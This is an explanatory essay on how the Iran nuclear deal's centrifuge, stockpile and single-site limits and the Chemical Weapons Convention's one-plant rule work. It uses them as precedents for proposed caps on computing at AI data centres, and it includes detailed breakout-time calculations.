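# Centrifuge limits and single-facility rules in nuclear and chemical agreements as precedents for caps on AI computing sites

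## Limits on facilities, and what a cap on an AI site would be

A facility limit is a rule in an international agreement that restricts how much of a dangerous technology a state may operate, where, or for what purpose, without banning the technology outright. Governments tend to use such limits when a technology has peaceful uses they want to keep. Enriched uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs, and chemists need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes. Two agreements rely heavily on such limits. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), concluded in 2015, restricted Iran's uranium enrichment plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, limits production of the most dangerous chemicals to one small plant per country, with narrow exceptions. Some researchers now want international limits on AI computing. One option is a site cap, which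 would limit the computing power that may be installed or run at a single AI facility.

### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which splits readily and releases energy. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is 1.27 percent heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight.

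Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, and *How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, explains the process. The plant first combines uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at about 56°C. Fluorine atoms all weigh the same, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. The gas then enters a rotor, a tube that can spin more than 60,000 times a minute and produce forces perhaps a million times stronger than gravity. Molecules with uranium-238 spend slightly more of their time near the wall, and molecules with uranium-235 slightly more near the centre. Heating one end of the tube makes the gas circulate, moving one way along the centre and the other way along the wall, which builds up the small difference along the length of the rotor. Pipes draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

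A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and handles very little gas, so engineers run many side by side as a "stage" and feed the enriched output of each stage into the next. Centrifuges connected this way form a cascade, which may have only a few stages or more than twenty. Supplying one large reactor may take several thousand centrifuges of moderate performance.

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. A reactor needs a large amount of slightly enriched uranium and a bomb needs a small amount of highly enriched uranium, but Oelrich and Barzashka point out that only the way the centrifuges are piped together has to change.

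By the time uranium is ordinary reactor fuel, a plant has already removed roughly four-fifths of the uranium-238 it would have to remove to make weapon-grade uranium. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, the JCPOA's limit for Iran, a plant has to remove about 809 of the uranium-238 atoms, leaving 184. To go on to 90 percent, it has to remove only about 183 more. (This calculation ignores the uranium-235 that real plants leave in the waste.) The amount of gas also shrinks along the way. The World Nuclear Association calculates that a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapon-grade material.

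The industry measures enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). The number needed depends on how much uranium the plant processes, how far it enriches the product and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste. By this measure, the share of the work done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 percent is lower than the atom count suggests, roughly two-thirds for a plant whose waste holds 0.25 percent uranium-235. A year's fuel for a large reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, put the work needed for one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium at about 4,000 SWU. At that rate, a plant just big enough to keep one reactor running could make material for about 35 bombs a year. Oelrich and Barzashka give a lower ratio of about ten, but even then a plant's size is no evidence that it is peaceful.

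Negotiators care about breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to break its limits. Having fewer centrifuges lengthens breakout time, which gives other governments more time to respond.

### The agreements and their inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states with peaceful nuclear programmes are not using them to make weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains that governments declare what nuclear material they hold, how much, where, and for what purpose, and inspectors then verify the declaration independently. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, which the agency calls safeguards. Inspectors cannot stop a government that wants to cheat. The IAEA says safeguards are meant to deter misuse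 through the risk of early detection. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The JCPOA added a second, stricter layer for one country, Iran, which concluded it on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its aim, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016), was to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted or suspended many of their sanctions after the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had carried out its first commitments. Most of the limits on enrichment were to last ten or fifteen years. The agreement no longer operates. Iran declared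 itself free of the agreement's restrictions on 18 October 2025, according to Iran Daily's *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival* (2025). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported in November that IAEA inspectors still had no access to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025.

The CWC works differently, since it applies the same rules to every member and has no end date. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and bans all chemical weapons, including their production, stockpiling and use. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, such as sarin. Members declare their relevant chemicals and facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition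 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check them, roughly as the IAEA does for nuclear material. The convention remains in force with 193 members, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. But in August 2026 it also had to verify the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported.

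### Equipment, place and use

Both agreements combine three kinds of restriction on facilities, and inspectors have to check each kind in a different way.

A limit on equipment fixes how much machinery a facility may have. The JCPOA capped the number of centrifuges that could enrich uranium at Natanz, Iran's main plant, at a little over 5,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* caps the volume of the vessels in which a country's one small plant may make Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting or measuring, even if the machines are not running when they visit. But a limit on the number of machines doesn't fix a plant's capacity, because some machines do more work than others. The World Nuclear Association gives European centrifuges a capacity of 40 to 100 separative work units (SWU) a year, while a very tall American design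 managed about 350, so 5,000 machines of one type can do several times the work of 5,000 of another. The JCPOA dealt with this by restricting Iran to its most primitive model for ten years. A cap on the number of chips at an AI site would have the same problem.

Limits on place restrict where an activity may happen. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium for fifteen years at Fordow, its second plant, which is underground and heavily fortified, and to build no new enrichment plants over the same period. The chemical rule is almost purely a limit on place, with one approved plant and a short list of exceptions. Such limits make violations easy to establish, because a plant found anywhere else is a violation whatever explanation its owner gives. But they do not help inspectors find that plant.

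Other limits restrict what a facility may be used for. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. Some of the centrifuges at Fordow could keep spinning, but only to make stable (non-radioactive) isotopes. Under the CWC, a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. These limits are the hardest to check, because the equipment may look the same in a compliant plant and a cheating one. Inspectors have to compare what goes in and what comes out with the records.

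Both agreements limited stockpiles as well as facilities. Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and a CWC member may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. These caps matter a good deal because a small plant that runs for long enough will produce a large stockpile. It is difficult to see what the equivalent cap for AI would be, because a training run produces a file, and anyone who holds the file can copy it.

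### What happens inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. The computers use specialised chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, or FLOP, each second at the precision developers typically use for training.

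The chips need very fast connections to one another. A large model does not fit on one chip, and developers split its training among thousands. These chips have to exchange results constantly because each step of the calculation builds on the one before. Slow links leave the chips idle much of the time, so a warehouse of unconnected chips would be a poor place to train a large model.

Power is the third requirement. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with the rest of the server and cooling included. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, more than the average demand of ten thousand American homes.

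A training run is the process that produces a model. The model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The computers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a very large number of times. Developers measure a run's size in total FLOP, the speed of the machines multiplied by the time they work. A thousand H100s at full speed would perform 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> in just under twelve days. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this one would probably take closer to a month.

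A cap on a data centre's computing capacity, like a cap on a centrifuge plant's enrichment capacity, makes the owner take longer to reach a given total but does not put any total out of reach. A centrifuge plant's capacity is measured in SWU per year, and a bomb takes a certain total of SWU. Likewise, a data centre's capacity is measured in FLOP per second, and training a model takes a certain total of FLOP. As with centrifuges, the same machines can do both harmless and worrying work. Chips that answer customers' questions during the day could be training a new model at night.

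### Why some people want a ceiling

The most far-reaching case for limits comes from people who think that advanced AI could escape human control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to build it safely. The institute regards human extinction as a realistic outcome otherwise. Their argument for restricting computing is mostly practical. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and the hardware for large runs is much easier to see than the algorithms are. The chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make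 them. The proposal would mainly limit training runs, by banning the largest, rather than cap the computing at each site. It would also keep any sizeable group of chips inside monitored facilities.

A site cap would be meant to gain time, as the centrifuge limits did. If no single building can train a model quickly, a government or company that breaks the rules needs longer to get a result, and others have longer to notice.

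A cap on AI sites faces serious objections. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms would let the same hardware do more, eroding any fixed cap, so they also want restrictions on research. A cap would also affect ordinary services that share the chips. Others may reject the premise that AI is dangerous enough to justify a cap. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome at least as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more, but most respondents put the chance lower or gave no such estimate. People who think the danger is remote will see no need to inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that a halt would also help with other problems, such as misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states.

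No international cap on AI sites is known to be in force as of December 2026, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement like theirs does not yet exist. The practical problems can still be worked on in advance, because the IAEA and the OPCW have decades of experience checking limits on facilities. Their inspectors count machines, seal equipment, install cameras, take samples and compare the results with what the government declared. A data centre has machines to count but no uranium gas to sample, and its owner may regard its computations as a commercial or military secret. It is unclear which of the older methods would work there.

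## From a centrifuge count to a year's warning

American negotiators wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. The White House announced this goal in April 2015, when it estimated breakout time at two to three months. The JCPOA limited centrifuge numbers, centrifuge models, uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and loosening any one of these limits would have shortened breakout time.

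### The limits in Annex I

For ten years, the agreement's technical annex (*Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service) limited Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges, all of the primitive IR-1 model, in no more than 30 cascades. Iran had to leave the cascades in their existing configuration, which was piped to make reactor fuel and is inefficient at making weapon-grade uranium. Before the deal, Iran had about 15,500 IR-1s at Natanz, of which about 9,200 were enriching uranium, and about 1,000 of the stronger IR-2m model, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*. The Harvard research centre wrote this guide while Congress was deciding whether to reject the agreement.

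Iran had to remove the surplus machines, along with their pipework and drive electronics, and store them at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, but it did not have to destroy them. IR-1s fail from time to time, and Iran could replace a failed machine with a stored one after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could build new IR-1s only if the stored stock fell to 500, and then only fast enough to keep it at that level.

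The 3.67 percent ceiling and the 300 kg stockpile cap were both set to last fifteen years. The stockpile cap applied to the weight of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. The White House estimated that Iran then had about 10,000 kg.

The stockpile cap meant Iran had to keep disposing of the enriched uranium it made. In *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (2015), David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that about 5,000 IR-1 centrifuges would produce 100 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a month, enough to reach the cap in three months. Under Annex I, Iran had to dilute any surplus to natural uranium or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium.

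Some enriched uranium did not count towards the 300 kg limit. Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors was exempt, and so was fuel made in Iran if a technical working group agreed that Iran could not easily turn it back into gas. The negotiators had not settled the criteria for the second exemption when they signed. Hinderstein (2025), in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks*, defends leaving such details for later and points out that the United States had a veto in the group's discussions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) warned that the exemptions could become substantial without careful policing.

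Iran also had about 230 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, some of it already in fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It had to make the rest into fuel plates, sell it abroad or dilute it. For fifteen years it could not build a plant to convert plates or scrap back into gas. Other countries would supply any more of this uranium that Iran needed in batches of about 5 kg, sending each batch only after the IAEA had verified that the previous one had gone into reactor fuel or into targets for making isotopes.

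The remaining limits were on better centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, and it had to dismantle two test cascades of 164 machines each. It could run a single IR-5 and up to ten IR-4s. The IR-6 and IR-8, its most promising designs, had to start as single machines and small cascades, and could reach 30 machines only after eight and a half years. None of this testing could add to the stockpile. With the IR-6 and IR-8, for example, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted gas through welded pipes, so that nobody could draw off either one. Iran could model new designs on computers, but it needed approval from the Joint Commission, the parties' oversight body, before testing a prototype.

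From the end of year 8, Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, but without rotors. After year 10, it could make complete machines at the same rate.

### Working out the breakout time

The usual calculation begins with the enrichment work, in SWU, needed for a bomb's worth of uranium. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium as feed and separates it into P kilograms of enriched product and W kilograms of waste. The fractions of uranium-235 in the three are x<sub>f</sub>, x<sub>p</sub> and x<sub>w</sub>. The work is then

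SWU = P·V(x<sub>p</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>w</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>f</sub>), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to pure uranium-235 or pure uranium-238. The formula therefore measures how much better sorted the uranium is when it leaves the plant than when it entered. Because all the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in the product or the waste, the amount of feed is F = P·(x<sub>p</sub> − x<sub>w</sub>)/(x<sub>f</sub> − x<sub>w</sub>).

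The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, called a significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235. That amount is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If the feed is natural uranium, with 0.711 percent uranium-235, and the waste contains 0.3 percent, the plant needs about 6,062 kg of feed and leaves about 6,035 kg of waste. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The enrichment work required is therefore 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU.

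Estimates of an IR-1's output differ. The Institute for Science and International Security uses 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* derives 0.79 from production records at Natanz. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gave a range of 0.75 to 1 in an analysis for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. At 0.9, a reasonable middle figure, 5,060 machines do 4,554 SWU a year and would take about 14 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium.

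Iran could start with the permitted stockpile, though, and much of the work on that uranium is already done. The 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 202.8 kg of uranium, and the rest is fluorine. By the same formula, each kilogram of uranium at 3.67 percent has already taken 4.66 SWU, so the stockpile saves about 944 SWU. That leaves 4,415 SWU, or just under 12 months' work. It would take ten and a half months if each machine produced 1.0 SWU a year, and 14 months if each produced 0.75.

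The same calculation can also give the centrifuge limit needed for a year's warning. To keep Iran a year from a bomb while it holds 300 kg of low-enriched gas, the limit has to be about 4,900 IR-1s, close to the agreement's 5,060. With no stockpile Iran could run about 5,950, and with 1,000 kg only about 2,450. Each extra 100 kg lowers the limit by roughly 350 centrifuges, and negotiators could trade machines against uranium at about that rate. The American government has not published its own calculation, so it is impossible to say whether the 5,060 came from one like this.

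### The same count with different machines

The table repeats the calculation for other stockpiles and for the IR-6. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that an IR-6 in a full-size cascade would do about 6.5 SWU a year, about seven times as much as an IR-1.

| Machines | Stockpile at 3.67 percent (kg of hexafluoride) | SWU still needed | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
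| 5,060 IR-1 | none | 5,360 | 14 months |
| 5,060 IR-1 | 300 | 4,415 | 12 months |
| 5,060 IR-1 | 1,000 | 2,210 | 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-6 | 300 | 4,415 | 7 weeks |
| 5,060 IR-6 | 1,000 | 2,210 | 3½ weeks |
| 700 IR-6 | 300 | 4,415 | 12 months |

With 5,060 centrifuges, Iran could be more than a year from a bomb's worth of uranium or less than a month from it. Replacing thousands of IR-1s with 700 IR-6s would leave a plant's capacity the same, though an inspector counting machines might think the plant had shrunk.

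The negotiators knew this, so they named the permitted model and also required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a procedure for measuring how much work the machines did. The Belfer Center guide interprets this requirement to mean that a significantly improved IR-1 would break the ten-year cap even if Iran added no machines.

The stockpile cap was harder to rely on because ordinary production keeps adding to the stockpile. Heinonen, writing for the Belfer Center, warned that at 100 kg a month Iran could cut its breakout time to half a year "within just a few months" without installing any centrifuges. That estimate is somewhat too short, since by the formula Iran would need about 700 kg above the cap, or seven months of normal output. Albright thought that a few hundred kilograms over the limit would bring breakout time to about 12 months or slightly below, and that the effect would become serious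 above 500 kg. He worried more that Iran would face little punishment for modestly exceeding the cap.

Enrichment level also affects breakout time, even when the weight of uranium stays the same. In the Institute's 2020 report *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard calculate that one bomb takes about 1,250 kg of hexafluoride at 3.5 percent but only 900 kg at 4.5 percent. That increase can shorten a breakout by 15 to 20 percent. Uranium at 20 percent is far more useful, because reaching that level takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The 3.67 percent ceiling and the rules on the 20 percent stock kept Iran from doing most of the enrichment work in advance.

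### The dispute over the official estimate

In a statement reproduced by The Iran Primer, the Obama administration said that specialists at the Energy Department and its laboratories had checked the technical proposals. Albright told the Senate in June 2015, less than three weeks before the deal, that American officials kept their method secret but had described it to him as similar to the one the Institute had developed with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. For about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of 3.5 percent hexafluoride, he estimated an average breakout time of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12. He agreed that the limits met the one-year goal if Iran had nothing else to draw on.

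The Wisconsin Project, a research group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, also estimated one year, but from different assumptions. It assumed a smaller bomb, with a 16 kg core, which shortens the time by lowering the work to about 4,000 SWU. But it also assumed slower machines, at 0.79 SWU, and started from natural uranium, ignoring the stockpile, and both of these choices lengthen the time. If Iran builds the smaller bomb, runs its machines at 0.9 SWU and uses its 300 kg stockpile, the time falls to about eight months. The two groups' agreement on one year is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

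Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued that the true warning time was about three months. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, he accepted that the official assumptions produced a year but disputed the assumptions. He first cut the amount of weapon-grade uranium in the bomb from 27 kg to 13 kg, the highest figure in a 1995 study for a bomb about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. That halved the time to six months. He then assumed that Iran would turn a sixth of its near-20 percent uranium back into gas, which reduced the time to four months. Reinstalling stored centrifuges, starting with the 1,000 IR-2s, cut another month.

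Kuperman was answering Graham Allison and Gary Samore's objections in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*. They said most experts thought a first bomb would need more material than an experienced designer's would. They expected Iran to have to ship out or dilute its enriched uranium in every form. They also said the IAEA would catch Iran at once if it touched the stored centrifuges, which would need weeks or even months of reassembly and repair.

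Neither side could prove how much material Iran would use in a bomb, because that depended on its designers' skill and the risk of failure its leaders would accept. Richard Nephew, an American official who had worked on the 2013 interim deal, argued in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that Iran would use more material to be surer of success, having risked so much to build the bomb. But the amount has a large effect on the estimate. The formula gives only about four months for 13 kg, even without Kuperman's other changes, because the permitted stockpile then covers a bigger share of the enrichment work.

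The final text largely answered Kuperman's objection about the 20 percent uranium, because it required Iran to make the loose oxide and scrap into fuel plates, export it or dilute it. The plates stayed in the country, but American officials left uranium out of their breakout estimates once Iran had mixed it with aluminium to make fuel. Albright objected that Iraq had prepared to recover uranium from reactor fuel in 1990. In about four months, Iraq covertly installed equipment to extract 33 kg of highly enriched uranium from research reactor fuel, and it would have needed one more month for testing and five for the recovery. The bombing of January 1991 stopped the work. Albright thought that Iran could work at least as fast and could install the equipment in secret before it broke out. He estimated that 50 kg of hexafluoride at nearly 20 percent would cut the average breakout time to 10 or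 11 months.

The stored machines were the most serious weakness in the official figure. Kuperman assumed that the administration had ignored all of them, but Albright and Burkhard say that the Energy Department's position allowed for the return of IR-1s and left out only the IR-2ms. They say that senior American officials, and later French ones, told one of them this several times. The Institute's model gives 12.4 months if only IR-1s return, and seven or eight if the IR-2ms do too.

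The model assumes that Iran could reinstall IR-1s at two cascades a month and all 1,000 IR-2ms within three months. At 3.7 SWU each, the IR-2ms would add about 3,700 SWU a year and nearly double the plant's capacity. A government racing for a bomb would probably take its best available machines out of storage. When Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, one of its early steps was to reinstall a cascade of IR-2ms.

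The simple calculation gives about the same answer as the Energy Department's assumptions, partly by luck. If stored IR-1s return at two cascades a month, the formula gives nine months, not 12. But the formula assumes an ideal plant, with every stage perfectly matched to the next, and Albright and Burkhard say that Iran's cascades were far from ideal. Iran would probably also have enriched in four steps, to 3.5 percent, then 20, then 60 and finally weapon grade, a process it got from Pakistan's programme, and each step adds losses. These inefficiencies would lengthen the time by roughly as much as the returning IR-1s would shorten it.

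Nephew had a good reason for keeping the spare IR-1s. Centrifuges break, and if Iran had destroyed its spares, it would have asked for a factory to make new ones. A legal factory would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to notice a secret one. He also doubted that Iran could bring its spares back quickly. At its fastest, between 2011 and 2013, Iran installed about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, so reinstalling 13,000 would take longer than the breakout. Neither argument applies to the IR-2ms. None of them were enriching uranium under the agreement, so Iran needed no spares for them, and reinstalling 1,000 machines is a much smaller job than reinstalling 13,000. But Iran's long-term plan was to bring them out of storage in year 11.

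The problem grew once Iran had built more advanced machines. In 2022, when governments were discussing a return to the agreement, the Institute estimated that putting the newer centrifuges into storage instead of destroying them would leave a breakout time of five to six months, according to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*. JINSA (2022), a Washington group that opposed a return to the deal, published its steps:

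- three weeks to reinstall equipment
- 15 weeks to make about 590 kg of 3.67 percent uranium
- two weeks to rearrange the cascades
- 4.7 weeks to reach 20 percent
- 1.5 weeks to reach 90 percent

JINSA gave the total as 6.5 months, although the steps add up to 26 weeks, or about six months. The first round of enrichment takes more than half of that time, which is why a small stockpile of low-enriched uranium gives so much warning.

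A few estimates were longer. An Iranian study claimed that Iran would need at least 18 months, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* rejected that figure.

Other specialists doubted that breakout time was the right measure. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that it covers only the time Iran would need to enrich enough gas for one bomb, although turning the gas into metal and building a weapon would take several more months. It also argues that Iran was very unlikely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested bomb, and would more probably have used a secret plant. Albright and Burkhard accept that making the weapon takes extra time, but they would not count on that time because Iran could do the work in small, hidden workshops. Producing weapon-grade uranium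 at a known plant was the last stage that inspectors could be fairly sure of seeing, so the Institute aimed for a realistic worst case, the shortest time consistent with what was known about Iran's programme. By that standard, the official year was too long, and seven or eight months was a better estimate of the warning that the limits gave.

### What Iran could build after year eight

The one-year warning time was due to shrink before the fifteen-year limits ended. Annex I referred to a long-term enrichment plan that Iran would submit to the IAEA, and the parties kept the plan secret. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and the Institute published long extracts the next month.

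For the first eight years, the plan largely repeated Annex I. In years 9 and 10, Iran would build up its capacity to make centrifuges and start the 30-machine tests of the IR-6 and IR-8. The large change came in years 11 to 13, when Iran would bring the stronger IR-2m and IR-4 machines into production and phase out the IR-1s. By the end of year 13, it would have 2,500 to 3,500 of the new machines.

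The exact number depended on each machine's output. If the IAEA's data showed that an IR-4 did 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could have 3,500. If it did 5 or more, Iran could have 2,500. Between those points the number fell as output rose, so the total stayed at about 12,500 SWU. Every eight months the parties would adjust the number if the measured performance had changed. This in effect capped capacity, and did so much better than a plain count would have. But it stopped working above 5 SWU, where the number of machines no longer fell. If Iran improved the machines to 6 SWU, it could keep all 2,500 and do 15,000 SWU a year. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out that this gave Iran a reason to spin its rotors faster, and found nothing in the published terms that forbade it.

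Iran also planned one full-size test cascade of 150 IR-6s and another of 84 IR-8s. With those included, the Institute put total capacity at 14,567 SWU a year at the end of year 13, about three times that of the original 5,060 IR-1s. It divided 12 months by three and estimated a breakout time of four months, but acknowledged that simple scaling might underestimate the time. A year earlier, it had estimated six months from conversations with American and European officials, which was also the goal one negotiator had described to Albright. The Arms Control Association had said the limits in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's total capacity the same. The plan shows this was wrong, since one of its stated objectives was "expanding enrichment capacity".

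The plan may also not have bound Iran firmly. It described its contents as voluntary commitments, and the Institute could not see what the other parties could do under the agreement if Iran went faster than planned. Iran had promised to make only as many centrifuges as were "consistent" with the plan, but nobody had defined the word. Iran could have read it as permission to make hundreds or thousands of extra machines, ready to install when the limits lifted.

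After year 13, the plan set no limits on IR-2ms and IR-4s. The annual limit on making IR-6s and IR-8s seems to have continued until year 15, along with the 300 kg cap and the 3.67 percent ceiling. Iranian officials talked of reaching 100,000 SWU a year, and one said it would take only a year and a half. Heinonen thought this might be an exaggeration, because Iran would first have to make many advanced centrifuges. If Iran did reach that capacity, the 4,415 SWU it needed on top of its permitted stockpile would take about 16 days.

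Some contributors to the Belfer Center guide expected breakout time to be two to three months by year 15, as before the deal, while others expected a few weeks. President Obama said that it would eventually fall "almost down to zero", as the Wisconsin Project's *The Iran Deal* reports. Albright had suggested a slower decline, in which Iran would deploy no advanced centrifuges before year 15 and its breakout time would shorten by no more than a month each year after year 10. His proposal would have left seven months' warning at the end, but the final agreement did not include it.

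## Permitting only one site: Natanz, Fordow and the chemical weapons rule

Iran's limit of 5,060 centrifuges was due to lapse after ten years, but the limit on where it could enrich uranium was to last fifteen. The annex published by the EEAS made Natanz Iran's only site for enrichment and enrichment research during those fifteen years. Between years 10 and 15, Iran could have installed more and better centrifuges at Natanz, but opening a second enrichment plant would still have broken the agreement.

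### What a rule about place adds

Because the nuclear deal permitted Iran to enrich uranium only at Natanz, a single centrifuge enriching uranium anywhere else was a violation. If the deal had capped Iran at 5,060 centrifuges without fixing their location, Iran could have spread them over ten plants. Inspectors would have had to count all ten at nearly the same time to be sure that Iran was not moving machines ahead of them. An intelligence agency that found an eleventh plant would have had to show that the machines there took the total above the cap. The single-site rule also deprived Iran of a cover story, since a government that may build several plants has an innocent reason to dig halls, lay heavy power cables and order special pipes in several places.

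Annex I confined all gas centrifuges and related equipment, whatever their purpose, to the places it listed. If the rule had covered only uranium, Iran could have described a hidden centrifuge hall as a laboratory for medical isotopes. For ten years, Iran also had to use centrifuges for any work on separating uranium isotopes, which ruled out lasers and other methods that need no centrifuge hall.

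Iran could do some centrifuge work outside Natanz. It could test centrifuges mechanically at a research centre in Tehran, test and balance machines destined for Fordow at its declared factories, and make stable isotopes at Fordow. None of this work used uranium, so it was still easy to tell what was allowed outside Natanz.

Annex I restricted both the location and the size of hot cells, the shielded chambers where technicians handle highly radioactive material and where a state could extract plutonium from spent fuel. For fifteen years, Iran could have them only beside two research reactors and its medical isotope plants. Iran needed the Joint Commission's approval for any chamber of six cubic metres or more.

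Iran moved its surplus centrifuges, including those from Fordow, into a hall of the main Natanz plant. Inspectors could check the working and stored machines on the same visit, but the stored ones were close to the halls where Iran might reinstall them. Storing them elsewhere would have created a second site with thousands of centrifuges.

### Fordow's conversion

The agreement required Iran to strip one of Fordow's two centrifuge wings completely, removing the centrifuges, the uranium pipework, the stations that fed gas in and drew it off, and eventually the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. Iran also had to remove two of the eight cascades in the other wing, leaving 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges in six cascades.

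Two of the six cascades, with 348 machines, had never held uranium gas. Iran was to adapt them with Russia to make stable isotopes, which meant disconnecting them from the uranium feed line and moving most of their pipework into storage. Iran had to remove only the crossover pipes from the other four. These pipes allowed one cascade to feed another, which helps a plant reach higher enrichment levels. Two of the four stood idle from the start, and two kept spinning without uranium until the isotope work was ready. Iran could use the machines in these four cascades as spares for the isotope cascades, which gave it 696 spares for 348 working machines, far more than it was likely to need.

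Fordow was to become a nuclear, physics and technology centre, with foreign researchers encouraged to take part. For fifteen years, Iran was not to enrich uranium, conduct enrichment research or keep any nuclear material there. Inspectors can check such a ban more easily than a cap because they do not have to work out how much uranium is too much. However, earlier enrichment had left traces, so the IAEA first had to establish how much old uranium remained in the plant.

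The 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges left at Fordow would have added little to a breakout from the permitted stockpile. At 0.9 SWU a year each, they could do about 940 SWU a year, so they would have needed 4.7 years to do the 4,415 SWU that remained for one bomb's worth. Adding them to the machines at Natanz would have cut the time from just under 12 months to a little under ten.

The result is very different if Iran starts with uranium enriched to 20 percent. By the same formula, turning 147 kg of it into one bomb's worth takes about 290 SWU if the plant leaves waste at 3.67 percent. Fordow's remaining machines could do that work in under four months. Iran had more than 147 kg before the deal, though some of it was already in reactor fuel. So the rule that removed uranium from Fordow and the rule that disposed of the 20 percent stock made each other more effective.

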